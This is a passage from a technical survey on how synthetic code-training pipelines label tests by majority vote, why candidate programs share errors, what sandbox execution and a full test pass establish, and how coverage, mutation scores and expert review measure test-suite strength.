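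On TACO, doubling the number of candidates from eight to sixteen reduced label errors only from 5.27 to 4.87 percent. The reduction would have been far larger if the candidates made their mistakes independently. For example, if seven independent programs each had an 80 percent chance of being right on an input, the majority would be wrong 3.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for fifteen programs. The small gain suggests that most of the remaining errors are ones the model makes repeatedly.

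The team also inspected 150 randomly chosen synthetic tasks by hand. This check is more relevant to new exercises because it does not rely on human-written problems. The reviewers judged 90.0 percent of the tasks well defined. The selected solution and the voted labels were each correct for 87.3 percent of the tasks. With a sample of this size, either figure could be off by about five percentage points.

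These results do not fit the low pass rates above. If 87.3 percent of solutions and 87.3 percent of label sets are correct, both are correct for at least 74.6 percent of tasks. Those solutions should pass all their tests unless they are too slow. The team drew the inspected tasks from its fine-tuning data, and the pass rates may describe a lower-quality collection of tasks or, as the duplicate table suggests, single attempts.

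Ninety-four percent of the wrong labels came from tasks that asked for a function without describing any input to read or output to print. Their tests ended up with empty expected outputs, probably because the candidate programs defined the function but printed nothing, and so agreed unanimously on an empty answer. Any program that prints nothing would pass such a test, whatever its function computes.

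This fault is easy to detect automatically, and the team added a rule that removes such tests before building the final training set. If the rule works as intended, label errors would remain in roughly one task in 150, though the sample is too small to measure a rate that low. The rule does not correct selected solutions that were wrong for other reasons. Despite these errors, students trained on the selected solutions did better than students trained on unselected ones.

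### When wrong programs agree

Voting relies on a well-defined problem usually having one correct output for each input and many possible wrong ones, so correct programs agree while wrong programs produce differing outputs. *rStar-Coder* gives this as the reason its method works.

The asymmetry weakens when one mistake is much more natural than the others. Forgetting about duplicates is the obvious mistake in the second-largest-value task, and every program that makes it returns 5 for [5, 5, 3]. The asymmetry also weakens when few outputs are possible, since any two programs that are wrong on the same input to a yes-or-no problem give the same answer. A faulty problem statement can cause errors in all the candidates at once, as could easily happen with the SelfCodeAlign task that gives the wrong count of "aba" in "abababa".

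Software engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system takes a majority vote on their outputs. The method assumes that the programs fail independently, but a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson found that independently written programs often failed on the same inputs. The causes include similar design strategies and shared readings of ambiguous specifications, according to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026).

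Nogueira and colleagues ran a similar experiment on model-written code. Twelve models solved 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages, with three kinds of prompt and five attempts for each combination. The expected outputs came from human-written solutions. The team discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then measured how often pairs of the remaining programs failed the same tests.

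If one program fails Fᵢ of T tests and another fails Fⱼ, chance alone would produce this many shared failures on average:

E = Fᵢ · Fⱼ / T

For two programs that each fail two tests out of ten, E is 0.4. The team then measured how far the observed number of shared failures, O, lies above this value, in units of the standard deviation:

Z = (O − E) / √Var, where Var = Fᵢ Fⱼ (T − Fᵢ)(T − Fⱼ) / (T²(T − 1))

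A value of 0 means the programs share as many failures as expected by chance. If the two programs in the example fail exactly the same two tests, Z is 3.0.

Across all pairs, the average was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases. Programs by the same model had more failures in common than programs by different models. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The team also read about 650 faulty programs and found that many with different failure patterns had the same underlying fault.

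Majority voting therefore gave only part of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. A single program was fully correct 88 percent of the time and a majority of five was correct 91 percent of the time, which was 44 percent of the possible improvement. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved 24 percent of it.

These results probably overstate the danger for voted labels. Two programs that fail the same test may return different wrong outputs, so their votes don't combine against the correct answer. Some tests are also harder than others, so even programs with unrelated faults will tend to fail the same ones. Nogueira and colleagues reduce this second problem, but do not remove it, by analysing edge cases separately.

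### Whether different models make different mistakes

If programs by one model share mistakes, the obvious remedy is to mix models. Wu and colleagues tried this in a separate comparison on 500 TACO tasks, using the same tests each time and changing only the voters:

| Candidate solutions | Correct voted labels |
|---|---|
| 4 by DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.91% |
| 2 by DeepSeek-R1-0528, 2 by Qwen3-235B | 92.55% |
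| 4 by DeepSeek-R1-0528, 4 by Qwen3-235B | 92.94% |

Replacing two of the four solutions with another model's removed about a quarter of the label errors, a gain of 2.64 points from a starting accuracy of 89.91 percent. Adding four more solutions to the mixed group helped much less. Elsewhere, the paper reports 94.39 percent for four solutions by the same model, also on 500 TACO tasks, and does not explain the difference. The 2.64-point gain is therefore meaningful only within this comparison.

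The second model may have helped because its mistakes were different or because it made fewer of them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate these two effects with a formula. They study models that judge whether claims are true, not models that write code, but the formula applies to any two fallible sources. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

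P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If two sources are each wrong 10 percent of the time and ρ is 0.36, both are wrong 4.2 percent of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3 percent, while halving both error rates and keeping ρ at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0 percent.

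These two values of ρ come from the paper. In one measurement, based on judgements read from the models' internal activations, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With a second way of reading the activations, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Replacing a strong model with a weaker one for variety can therefore increase shared errors.

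Evidence on who should write the tests supports the same conclusion. In Sion and April's study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote both the programs and tests for them, which caught 85.1 percent of 46 planted faults. When the same model wrote tests in a fresh conversation, first from the specification alone and then with the program in view, it caught 95.4 percent. GPT-5.5 caught 85.1 percent following the same two steps. The study compares only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5's lower score may reflect its ability at this task rather than its different origin. Each planted fault was a small change to a separate reference program, and the programs Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote were all correct. Its original tests therefore missed faults because they left out cases rather than because they repeated a mistake in its code.

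When Gureja and colleagues compared one test writer with three, the trained student's scores rose in C++ and Java but not in Python or JavaScript. They measured only the student, so the comparison does not show how many wrong answer keys each arrangement produced or whether several writers produced the same wrong keys.

OpenCodeInstruct provides less direct evidence of dependence. The same model wrote each solution and its ten tests, and the pass rates cluster at 0 and 1. If each test instead had an independent 30 percent chance of failing, only 2.8 percent of solutions would pass all ten and almost none would fail all ten.

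The bunching at 1 could occur because a model that misunderstands a task may write a wrong solution and ten tests that agree with it. But a correct solution with correct tests also scores 1, and a solution with a misspelled function name fails every test and scores 0. These causes can't be distinguished from the pass rates, so a perfect score in this dataset is not ten independent confirmations that the solution is correct.

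### Tests on which the candidates disagree

Voting gives the clearest answers on inputs where nearly all the candidate programs agree, but those inputs are the least useful for telling correct programs from wrong ones. A pipeline also needs a rule for handling inputs where more of them disagree.

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that mutual verification tends to lose the hard tests because the candidates fail to agree on them. Their example is a problem from the rStar-Coder dataset about arranging flowers in a row of 2n − 2 spaces. The problem statement allows *n* from 3 to 30, but the tests stop at 9. The team wrote a brute-force program that passes every test. For n = 9 it follows at most about 33,000 branches and finishes quickly, but for n = 30 the number could exceed 10¹⁷, and the program would never finish in practice.

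The suite is clearly too weak, but voting may not be the cause. Zhu and colleagues call the lack of consensus a likely cause but did not measure it. According to the algorithm printed in *rStar-Coder*, the generator sets the size of an input to a whole number from 1 to 9 or to a power of ten, so for this problem it would never have produced a value between 11 and 30 for the candidate solutions to vote on. The paper also describes discarding whole problems, rather than individual tests, when too few solutions agree.

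Discarding whole problems has a similar drawback, since solutions are most likely to disagree on hard problems. For this reason, rStar-Coder lowered its agreement threshold for the harder Codeforces tasks, which kept more of those tasks but made their expected outputs less certain.

X-Coder keeps inputs on which candidate programs disagree and labels each with the most common answer, even if only a few candidates returned it. It then gives the largest inputs the most weight in choosing a solution, but slow or careless programs are most likely to fail on those inputs, so their labels may be among the least reliable.

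Candidates can disagree even when the label is right. When Wu and colleagues compared their two ways of producing inputs, the candidates agreed less on inputs from generator programs (78.8 percent) than on inputs the model wrote directly (82.0 percent). Yet known correct solutions passed more of the generator-based tests. Keeping only the inputs with the highest agreement would have favoured the directly written ones, which produced more faulty tests.

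## What a pass proves about syntax and meaning

Once a problem has test inputs and expected outputs, the sandbox can run a solution on them. The solution goes through several stages before any test compares its outputs with the expected ones, and each stage catches different kinds of errors.

### One solution in the sandbox

Suppose a model answers the second-largest-value task with the sentence "This function goes through the list once and never sorts it", followed by this program:

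```python
# Program C
def second_largest(xs):
    distinct = sorted(set(xs))
    if len(distinct) < 2:
        return Nil
    return distinct[-2]
```

The sentence is false, because the program does sort the list. The program also has a bug. For a list with fewer than two distinct values, it should return None but returns Nil, a name that neither Python nor the program defines. Program C still passes the three-line suite.

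| Stage | What happens | Errors that stop a solution here |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | A script copies the code out of the model's response | No code, or stray text mixed into the code |
| Parse | Python reads the whole file and checks its grammar | Missing brackets, bad indentation, unfinished strings |
| Load | Python runs the lines outside any function, including imports, and defines the functions | Missing libraries, undefined names in those lines |
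| Call | The function runs on each test input | Crashes, endless loops, excessive memory use |
| Compare | The test checks the returned value against the expected output | Wrong answers on the tested inputs |

The extraction script leaves out the false sentence, so no later stage can detect it. Extraction can also ruin a good program. *HPC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-performance computing code, has a category for responses with leftover delimiters or prose where the source code should be. These made up 3.5, 8.0 and 34.1 percent of compilation failures in its three sets of results, and better post-processing could fix them.

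Python parses the whole file before it runs the first line, so a missing bracket stops the program even in a branch that no test reaches. But it looks up a name only when it runs the line containing that name. The line `return Nil` is grammatically valid, and the tests never run it because all three lists in the suite have at least two distinct values. The input [7] would reach that line and crash the program.

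A C++ or Rust compiler would have rejected the undefined name before the program ran. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) examines 86,726 failed samples of model-written code in four compiled languages, of which 52,669 failed to compile and 34,057 failed while running. Rust, which has the strictest checks, accounted for 23,416 of the compilation failures. When a Rust program passes its tests, the compiler has already checked the names and types in every branch, whereas any lines of a Python program that the tests didn't run have been checked only for syntax.

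A correct solution fails at the loading stage if the sandbox lacks a library it imports, and it can also fail because of how the pipeline combines it with its tests. *ACT* (2025) describes a fine-tuning pipeline for translating code between programming languages, which has to arrange the code and tests in the files that each language's testing framework expects. In Go, import statements may appear only once, at the top of a file, so a correct solution and a correct test can fail if a script simply joins them.

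The final comparison can be too loose or too strict. Python treats 2 as equal to 2.0 and True as equal to 1, so a solution that returns the wrong type may pass. Python also stores decimal fractions approximately, so 0.1 + 0.2 does not equal 0.3, and a correct calculation may fail.

### What the sandbox can check without expected outputs

In software testing, a test oracle is a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. Barr, Harman and colleagues surveyed about 700 publications on how to obtain one in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015). They call the detection of obvious faults, such as crashes, an implicit oracle. An implicit oracle requires no knowledge of the task, and all the stages before the comparison work this way.

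Some pipelines only need code that runs. In *ExecVerify*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for teaching a model to predict what a program returns. Whatever the program returned was the right answer by definition, so they removed only cases with crashes, timeouts, overlong outputs and similar failures. This left 201,537 of 239,992 cases with model-written inputs (a 16 percent loss) and 191,463 of 239,466 with altered inputs (a 20 percent loss).

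An implicit oracle is too weak to check solutions to a stated problem. It would pass Program A on every list with at least two items, including [5, 5, 3], where the program returns the wrong value. The execution filter is just as weak if its tests don't check the program's output. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) describes a test generator that sometimes writes only a placeholder, "assertTrue(true)", which passes whatever the program returns. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) uses the term "silent horror bugs" for cases where tests pass although the code is or may be wrong, and identifies faulty assertions as the main cause.

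Less extreme cases are harder to spot. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) used test suites generated by Pynguin, an automatic tool that is not a language model. Of the 78 suites inspected, nine contained no explicit assertion and only expected the program to raise an exception.

### Limits of the sandbox

A program's behaviour depends on more than its explicit input, so Barr and colleagues include platform settings and resource limits in the stimulus that a test applies. For example, a correct program that needs to download a file will fail in a sandbox without internet access. The order in which Python lists a set of words can also change between runs, so a solution that relies on it may pass once and fail the next time.

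The sandbox needs a time limit because no general method can determine whether a program will ever finish. If the limit is on elapsed time, the result also depends on the machine's speed and how many other programs are running on it.

A program that times out may be correct but slow, stuck in an endless loop, or on its way to a wrong answer. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning for code, reclassified submissions that had exceeded their limits and found that a substantial fraction of the timeouts were programs that were running out of memory but reached the time limit first.

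The test can also be at fault. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) ran generated tests on solutions already verified as correct and removed tests that caused many timeouts. Without verified solutions, a developer can't easily tell whether a timeout comes from an unreasonable input or an inefficient program.

### Where failures occur

Ahmad and colleagues chart the types of error in OpenCodeInstruct's failed tests but discuss only the extreme cases in the text. They attribute the many solutions that fail all ten tests to incorrect tests or to programs that are impractical to run, for example because they time out.

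*Evolution Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports why attempts were removed from a fine-tuning dataset in which each new program modifies a parent program. Of the 6,321 attempts removed for errors, 901 ran out of time and 794 finished with numerically wrong outputs. Only five failed the syntax check and two failed on import, though some attempts that recorded only an error message may also have had syntax errors. More than half of the 6,321 were removed because the parent program had no score to compare against, which had nothing to do with the new program.

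The division also depends on the problems. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) compares problems in P, which have reasonably fast algorithms, with NP-complete problems, which have no known fast algorithm.

| Problems | Wrong answers | Crashes | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 46.6% of failed tests | 23.2% | 30.2% |
| NP-complete | 33.2% | 44.1% | 22.7% |

Models differed just as much. Strong models rarely timed out, while two mid-sized Gemma 3 models timed out on 60 to 70 percent of the tests they failed on P problems.

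Syntax errors have become rare in code by recent models. In *SciCodePile* (2026), a benchmark for scientific programming, they made up 85 to 87 percent of the failures of the StarCoder2 models, which have had no instruction tuning, while GPT-4o's failures mostly occurred as the tests were running. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports syntax errors in 27 percent of GPT-4's attempts and 1 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's. Those attempts were at writing annotations for proving programs correct, which are less familiar to models than ordinary Python. The parser should therefore remove little from a recent teacher model's output, so the filter's value depends mainly on the tests.

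Checking that code runs can still help where models often fail to write runnable code. *LLM4Cov* (2026) concerns testbenches, programs that feed inputs to a simulated chip design. The researchers fine-tuned a model on each of two datasets of the same size, one with execution filtering and one without. The model's testbenches compiled and ran to completion 83.9 percent of the time with filtering and 70.6 percent without it. The comparison does not measure whether the testbenches would detect a faulty chip.

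### What a full pass establishes

With a pass threshold of τ = 1, a pass means that the program returned values the tests accepted as equal to the expected outputs, for the inputs tested, in the test environment and within its time and memory limits.

In his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) called testing an effective way to find bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". He argued that only a convincing proof could greatly increase confidence in a program, and that programmers should develop the two together.

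*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains that testing every possible input can prove a function correct if the number of inputs is finite. A function of two true-or-false values, for example, needs only four tests. For other functions, tests can still show whether the function is correct on the inputs they cover. But the second-largest-value function accepts lists of any length, so no finite test suite covers all its inputs.

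Barr and colleagues express the two possible errors of a test oracle in formal terms. Let D(a) mean that the oracle accepts a behaviour *a*, and let G(a) mean that *a* really is correct, according to an imaginary oracle that is always right. The oracle is

- sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so everything it accepts is correct
- complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so it accepts everything that is correct.

An execution filter is sound if it never accepts an incorrect program and complete if it never rejects a correct one. In general, an oracle cannot be both. A test with the right expected output can still check one run perfectly, but the filter accepts or rejects a whole program based on a few such checks, and the program may behave differently on other inputs.

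A full pass leaves these questions open:

- Does the program work on other inputs? Program C passes three tests and crashes on [7].
- Are the expected outputs right? The sandbox establishes only that the program and the tests agree, which they may do because of a shared error.
- Is the program fast enough for large inputs? A program that compares every pair of numbers makes three comparisons on a list of three, but about five billion on a list of 100,000.
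- Is it secure? Nogueira, Vieira and Campos found that model-written code often lacks basic input checks or uses memory unsafely. Such faults may have no effect in normal use, so ordinary tests won't detect them.
- Is it readable? Misleading variable names and comments have no effect on the returned values.
- Is the explanation true? If the training sample includes the whole response to the second-largest-value task, the student also learns from the false sentence about not sorting the list.

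The last problem also affects datasets that explain a program's execution step by step. As Tang and colleagues point out, supervised fine-tuning rewards the student for reproducing the teacher's text and does not check each intermediate step. Running the code can confirm an explanation's final output even when the reasoning that led to it is false.

### How much evidence random tests provide

A simple calculation shows how strong the evidence from a pass could be if the tests were random. A program's failure rate, as Yoo defines it in *Random Testing*, is the share of all possible inputs on which it fails. Call this share ε. A test with a randomly drawn input and a correct expected output then has a probability of 1 − ε of passing. For *n* independent tests, the probabilities multiply:

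P(all n tests pass) = (1 − ε)ⁿ

A program that fails on 5 percent of inputs passes ten such tests with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. To find how many tests would reduce this below 5 percent, solve

0.95ⁿ < 0.05

n > ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

so 59 tests are needed. For a program that fails on 1 percent of inputs, the number rises to 299. Rarer faults need proportionally more tests, roughly 3/ε for the same 5 percent limit.

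The failure rate depends on how the inputs are drawn. Program A fails on 19 of the 40 short lists from the generator program shown earlier. Its chance of passing ten tests drawn at random from these lists, with repeats allowed, is (21/40)¹⁰, or about 0.16 percent. It fails on only about one in 40,000 of the generator's long random lists, so it would pass ten tests drawn from those 99.98 percent of the time.

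### Why model-chosen tests are different

A model doesn't draw its test inputs at random, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the chance that a wrong program passes.

It overestimates this chance when the model picks inputs where faults are likely. A model that includes duplicates can expose the fault in Program A with a single test, such as [5, 5, 3], while a tester using random long lists would need tens of thousands. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) distinguishes tests that try to find failures from tests that try to establish confidence in a program. Edge cases are good for finding failures, but passing them doesn't directly measure how often the program would fail in ordinary use.

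The formula underestimates the chance of passing when the tests resemble one another. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of including a test with duplicates when it writes a suite, and Program A fails only tests with duplicates. Program A then has a 50 percent chance of passing the whole suite, whether the suite has ten tests or a hundred, because the extra tests are not independent.

Yoo notes that developers tend to see what should work in their own code rather than what should not, and that random inputs avoid this bias. The same bias can arise when a model writes tests for its own solution, so the tests may miss the solution's errors.

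The calculation also assumes that the expected outputs are correct, but a model may write wrong ones. Without more evidence about the test writer, (1 − ε)ⁿ is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound for model-written tests.

### How many kept solutions are correct

Even with random tests, the 60 percent calculated above is the chance that a program with a particular failure rate passes, not the chance that a passing program is wrong. A developer cares about the purity of the kept set, meaning the share of kept solutions that are correct. Purity also depends on how many solutions were correct before filtering.

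Let

- *p* be the share of all solutions that are correct
- *a* be the probability that a correct solution passes
- *b* be the probability that a wrong solution passes.

A share *pa* of all solutions is then correct and passes, and a share (1 − p)b is wrong and passes. Dividing the correct passes by all the passes gives

P(correct | pass) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose correct solutions pass 90 percent of the time and wrong ones 20 percent. For 1,000 solutions to easy problems, of which 60 percent are correct, and 1,000 to hard problems, of which 20 percent are correct, the result is:

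| | Easy problems (p = 0.6) | Hard problems (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions that pass | 540 | 180 |
| Wrong solutions that pass | 80 | 160 |
| Purity of the kept set | 87% | 53% |

The tests are equally accurate in both cases, but almost half of the solutions kept for the hard problems are wrong because there were more wrong solutions before filtering.

The same formula in terms of odds makes the effect of the tests clearer:

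(correct passes) / (wrong passes) = p/(1 − p) × a/b

With these rates, a/b is 4.5, so the filter multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong solutions by 4.5. To reach 87 percent purity on the hard problems, it would have to multiply the ratio by 27. If correct solutions still passed 90 percent of the time, wrong ones could pass only about 3 percent of the time instead of 20.

False rejects also reduce purity, because they remove only correct solutions. If wrong answer keys halved *a* from 0.9 to 0.45 and left *b* unchanged, purity on the easy problems would fall from 87 to 77 percent.

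Both *a* and *b* will also change with difficulty. Wrong answer keys are likely to be more common on hard problems, which lowers *a*. Hard problems could lower *b*, because wrong solutions may fail more obviously, or raise it, because the mistakes may be subtler. *b* also rises if the pipeline retries failed solutions until one passes.

The error rates that Zhou and colleagues measured for AutoCode on existing contest problems give realistic values of a = 0.859 and b = 0.037. With these values, purity would be 97 percent for p = 0.6 and 85 percent for p = 0.2. AutoCode had reference solutions, however, so a filter without them would probably do worse.

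A developer can't calculate purity from the pass rate alone. In the easy example, 62 percent of all solutions pass. The pass rate would be the same if only 30 percent of solutions were correct and the tests passed all of these and about 46 percent of wrong ones, but purity would then be only 48 percent. A developer can distinguish these cases only by checking some solutions independently.

In *InfoSynth* (Garg, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote Python problems, solutions and tests for six benchmark datasets of roughly 1,000 problems each. Filtering removed 16 to 57 percent of the problems, depending on the dataset. The team then inspected 100 problems per dataset by hand and found that in 96 to 98 percent of them, the solution and tests were fully correct and consistent with the problem statement. With a sample of 100, a result of 97 percent is compatible with a true share of about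 91 to 99 percent.

The execution filter is only partly responsible for this high purity. GPT-4o could revise both its solution and its tests until they agreed. The pipeline also had it reword the problem statements to specify obscure edge cases, such as whether to return None or -1 for an empty list. If the original statement left such a case open, the new wording could make the existing solution correct without changing its code.

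## Wrong programs that pass weak tests

The three-line suite for the second-largest-value task is weak, meaning that its expected outputs are all correct but some wrong programs still pass it. Program A is wrong but passes because no list in the suite repeats its maximum or has fewer than two items.

The strength of a test suite is its power to reject wrong programs. For a set W of wrong programs that attempt the same problem,

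strength(T; W) = (number of programs in W that fail at least one test in T) / (number of programs in W)

With a pass threshold of τ = 1, this equals 1 − b, where b is the probability that a wrong solution passes. The value depends on W, because a suite may reject every program that crashes on short lists but accept every program that only mishandles duplicates. For a training set, the programs that matter are the wrong solutions the teacher model actually writes, but a developer without a trusted reference can't tell which ones those are. Developers and researchers therefore often measure something easier, usually coverage or the mutation score.

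### Coverage and mutation score

*Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025) defines line coverage as the percentage of a program's executable lines that the tests run. The input [1, 2, 3] alone gives Program A full line and branch coverage without revealing the bug.

Line coverage and branch coverage can differ. In Program B, the same input runs both lines of the body but tests only one of the two outcomes of the "if", so line coverage is 100 percent and branch coverage is 50 percent.

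The mutation score comes closer to measuring a test suite's strength. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small change meant to introduce a fault. A test "kills" a mutant if the original program passes the test and the mutant fails it. The score is the share of mutants that the suite kills, leaving out those that behave exactly like the original. For example, changing "> 1" to ">= 2" in Program B doesn't affect its behaviour, so no test could detect the change.

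Here are six mutants of Program B and their results on the three-line suite:

| Change to Program B | Result |
|---|---|
| `distinct[-2]` becomes `distinct[-1]` | Killed by [1, 2, 3] |
| `distinct[-2]` becomes `distinct[-3]` | Killed by [1, 2, 3] |
| `> 1` becomes `> 2` | Killed by [10, 4] |
| `> 1` becomes `> 0` | Survives |
| `None` becomes `0` | Survives |
| `set(xs)` becomes `xs` | Survives |

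The tests catch 3 of the 6 mutants, a mutation score of 50 percent. Adding two tests, [5, 5, 3] with the expected answer 3 and [7] with the expected answer None, would raise the score to 100 percent.

Coverage and mutation score can differ widely. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports test suites with 100 percent coverage and a mutation score of 4 percent.

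*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) compared coverage with mutation score on more than 100,000 tests that 11 models wrote for 318 Java methods. The methods came from real projects, and each had a buggy version and a fixed one. Among suites by the same model, the correlation between coverage and mutation score was mostly below 0.2. Between models it was much higher, up to 0.82 for branch coverage, so coverage is more useful for comparing models than for comparing suites by the same model. The correlation between the number of tests and the mutation score was only 0.03.

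These results apply when the model sees correct code. When the code might contain the bug the tests are supposed to find, as in a synthetic exercise, Zhao and colleagues found that coverage no longer reliably indicated how many bugs the suites detected. They did not calculate mutation scores for this case, because mutation testing starts by discarding every test that the original program fails. For Program A, it would discard the correct test for [5, 5, 3], which is the one that exposes the bug.

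*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* looks instead at the kinds of input that tests contain. Four models wrote tests for 895 complex Java functions. Where a Boolean argument was relevant, the tests covered its possible values more than 93 percent of the time on average. But they covered empty inputs in 38.8 percent of the relevant cases, null inputs (Java's equivalent of None) in 34.8 percent and negative numbers in 23.8 percent. Tests for simple functions had the same gaps, but smaller ones. Ordinary and unusual values often run the same lines of code, so line coverage doesn't reveal these gaps.

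### Where the extra-test method began

A weak test suite is usually exposed by running the programs it accepted on a much larger one. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* introduced this method for code benchmarks in 2023, under the name EvalPlus. ChatGPT, given the reference solution to each HumanEval problem, wrote about 30 inputs. A program then altered these repeatedly, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to make about 1,000 more. Hand-written conditions on about half of the problems removed invalid inputs, and the reference solution supplied the expected outputs. The average suite grew from 9.6 tests to 764.1.

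One of the newly exposed programs was meant to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order, without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted them but then converted the result to a set before returning it, and a Python set doesn't preserve order. The numbers happened to come out sorted on the original test inputs, but not when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4 to 76.2 percent on the larger test suites, so about one in seven of the solutions that had passed the original tests failed. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests overtook it. The weak tests had therefore inflated the models' scores and distorted comparisons between them.

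The EvalPlus team also reduced the large suites in several ways. Each reduced suite kept the original tests and added only the extra tests needed to preserve one property of the full suite. A lower pass rate means the suite caught more wrong solutions.

| Tests used | Average number per problem | GPT-4's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Enough to keep the branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
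| Enough to kill the same mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Enough to reject the same wrong solutions by other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All of HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% |

The full suite lowered the pass rate by 12.2 points. Tests chosen to preserve branch coverage lowered it by 2.4 points, tests chosen using mutants by 5.5, and tests chosen using other models' wrong solutions by 9.7. About four well-chosen tests per problem thus produced most of the drop that 750 did, and real mistakes were the best guide for choosing them.

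The team also found errors in the human-written reference solutions for 18 of the 164 problems, ten of them errors of logic. One solution was supposed to check dates but rejected 31 December 1999 because it lacked a pair of brackets, and the problem's original tests didn't catch the mistake. EvalPlus depends on correct references, so the team had to reimplement them before it could trust the new expected outputs. Synthetic exercises have no human-written references to start from.

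### Model-written suites under expert review

Gureja and colleagues had programmers examine test suites from their synthetic-data pipeline. They drew 300 Python samples, 200 that the model-written tests had accepted and 100 that they had rejected. The model wrote these tests from the "minimal" prompt, the simplest of the three the team compared.

Junior coding experts first judged whether each suite was correct and complete. They then wrote more tests for edge cases and error handling, using the problem and the existing tests but without seeing the solution. Two senior experts reviewed the juniors' tests and could correct them or add more. The team then ran every solution on the synthetic tests and on those written by the juniors and seniors.

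Only 21 percent of the synthetic suites were both correct and complete. Another 53.6 percent were correct but incomplete, like the suite that Program A passes. The chart of these results leaves out 27 samples that the reviewers marked "unsure". The paper gives an overall correct rate of 76.3 percent, slightly more than the two groups combined, without explaining the difference. By either figure, incomplete suites were about twice as common as incorrect ones.

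The team measured how often two sets of tests gave the same verdict with Cohen's kappa, written κ. It corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of samples on which the verdicts agree, and pₑ is the share expected if the verdicts were unrelated but each set of tests passed as many samples as it did. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

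Between the synthetic tests and the expert-verified ones, κ was 0.07. The following numbers give the same value:

| | Passes the experts' tests | Fails the experts' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tests accept (200) | 113 | 87 |
| Synthetic tests reject (100) | 49 | 51 |

The verdicts agree on 113 + 51 = 164 of the 300 samples, so pₒ is 54.7 percent. The synthetic tests pass two-thirds of the samples and the experts' tests 54 percent, so chance agreement is

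pₑ = 0.667 × 0.54 + 0.333 × 0.46 ≈ 0.513

and κ = (0.547 − 0.513) / (1 − 0.513) ≈ 0.07.

The 49 in the table comes from the study, in which 49 percent of the samples that the synthetic tests rejected passed the junior experts' tests. The 113 is the count that then reproduces the published κ, so the table is only an approximate reconstruction. With such a κ, the filter contributes little, since about 57 percent of the samples it accepts pass the experts' tests, compared with 49 percent of those it rejects.

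Most of this disagreement remained when the team kept only suites that the experts had judged correct; κ rose only to 0.09. Unless the experts misjudged them, those suites reject only wrong solutions, so the remaining disagreement must come largely from cases that one set of tests includes and the other omits, rather than from wrong answer keys.

The experts' tests may also have rejected some solutions that met every stated requirement, because the experts were asked to test error handling, which a task may leave unspecified. A sample that the filter rejected but that passed the juniors' tests could be a correct solution or a wrong one that the juniors also missed.

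Agreement between the junior and senior experts' tests was much higher, with a κ of 0.77. However, the seniors started from the juniors' tests, so the two groups would probably have agreed less if they had worked separately.

### How strong current models' suites are

DeepSeek-V3 wrote the test suites in that study, and newer models write better tests. Two benchmarks from late 2026 measure the improvement, though their tasks are larger than a typical synthetic exercise.

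*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents detailed specifications of 165 open-source command-line applications, but not their code, and had them write a complete test suite for each. There were 74 mutants per application on average, and each mutant broke one requirement.

| Model | Tests that the correct program passes | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% |
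| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% |

Nearly all the tests written by the two strongest models were valid, but their suites missed about half of the faults. The same models also wrote programs from these specifications that passed about 92 percent of the reference tests, so they had understood most of the requirements.

In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol could run the correct program while writing its tests. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4 to 98.4 percent, but the mutation score rose only from 37.7 to 38.1 percent. More accurate expected outputs do not help much when the suite lacks the inputs that would reveal a fault. In one application, a search command has to accept several files, and a mutant ignores all but the first. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with a single file and missed the fault, while Claude Opus 5 used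 two and found it.

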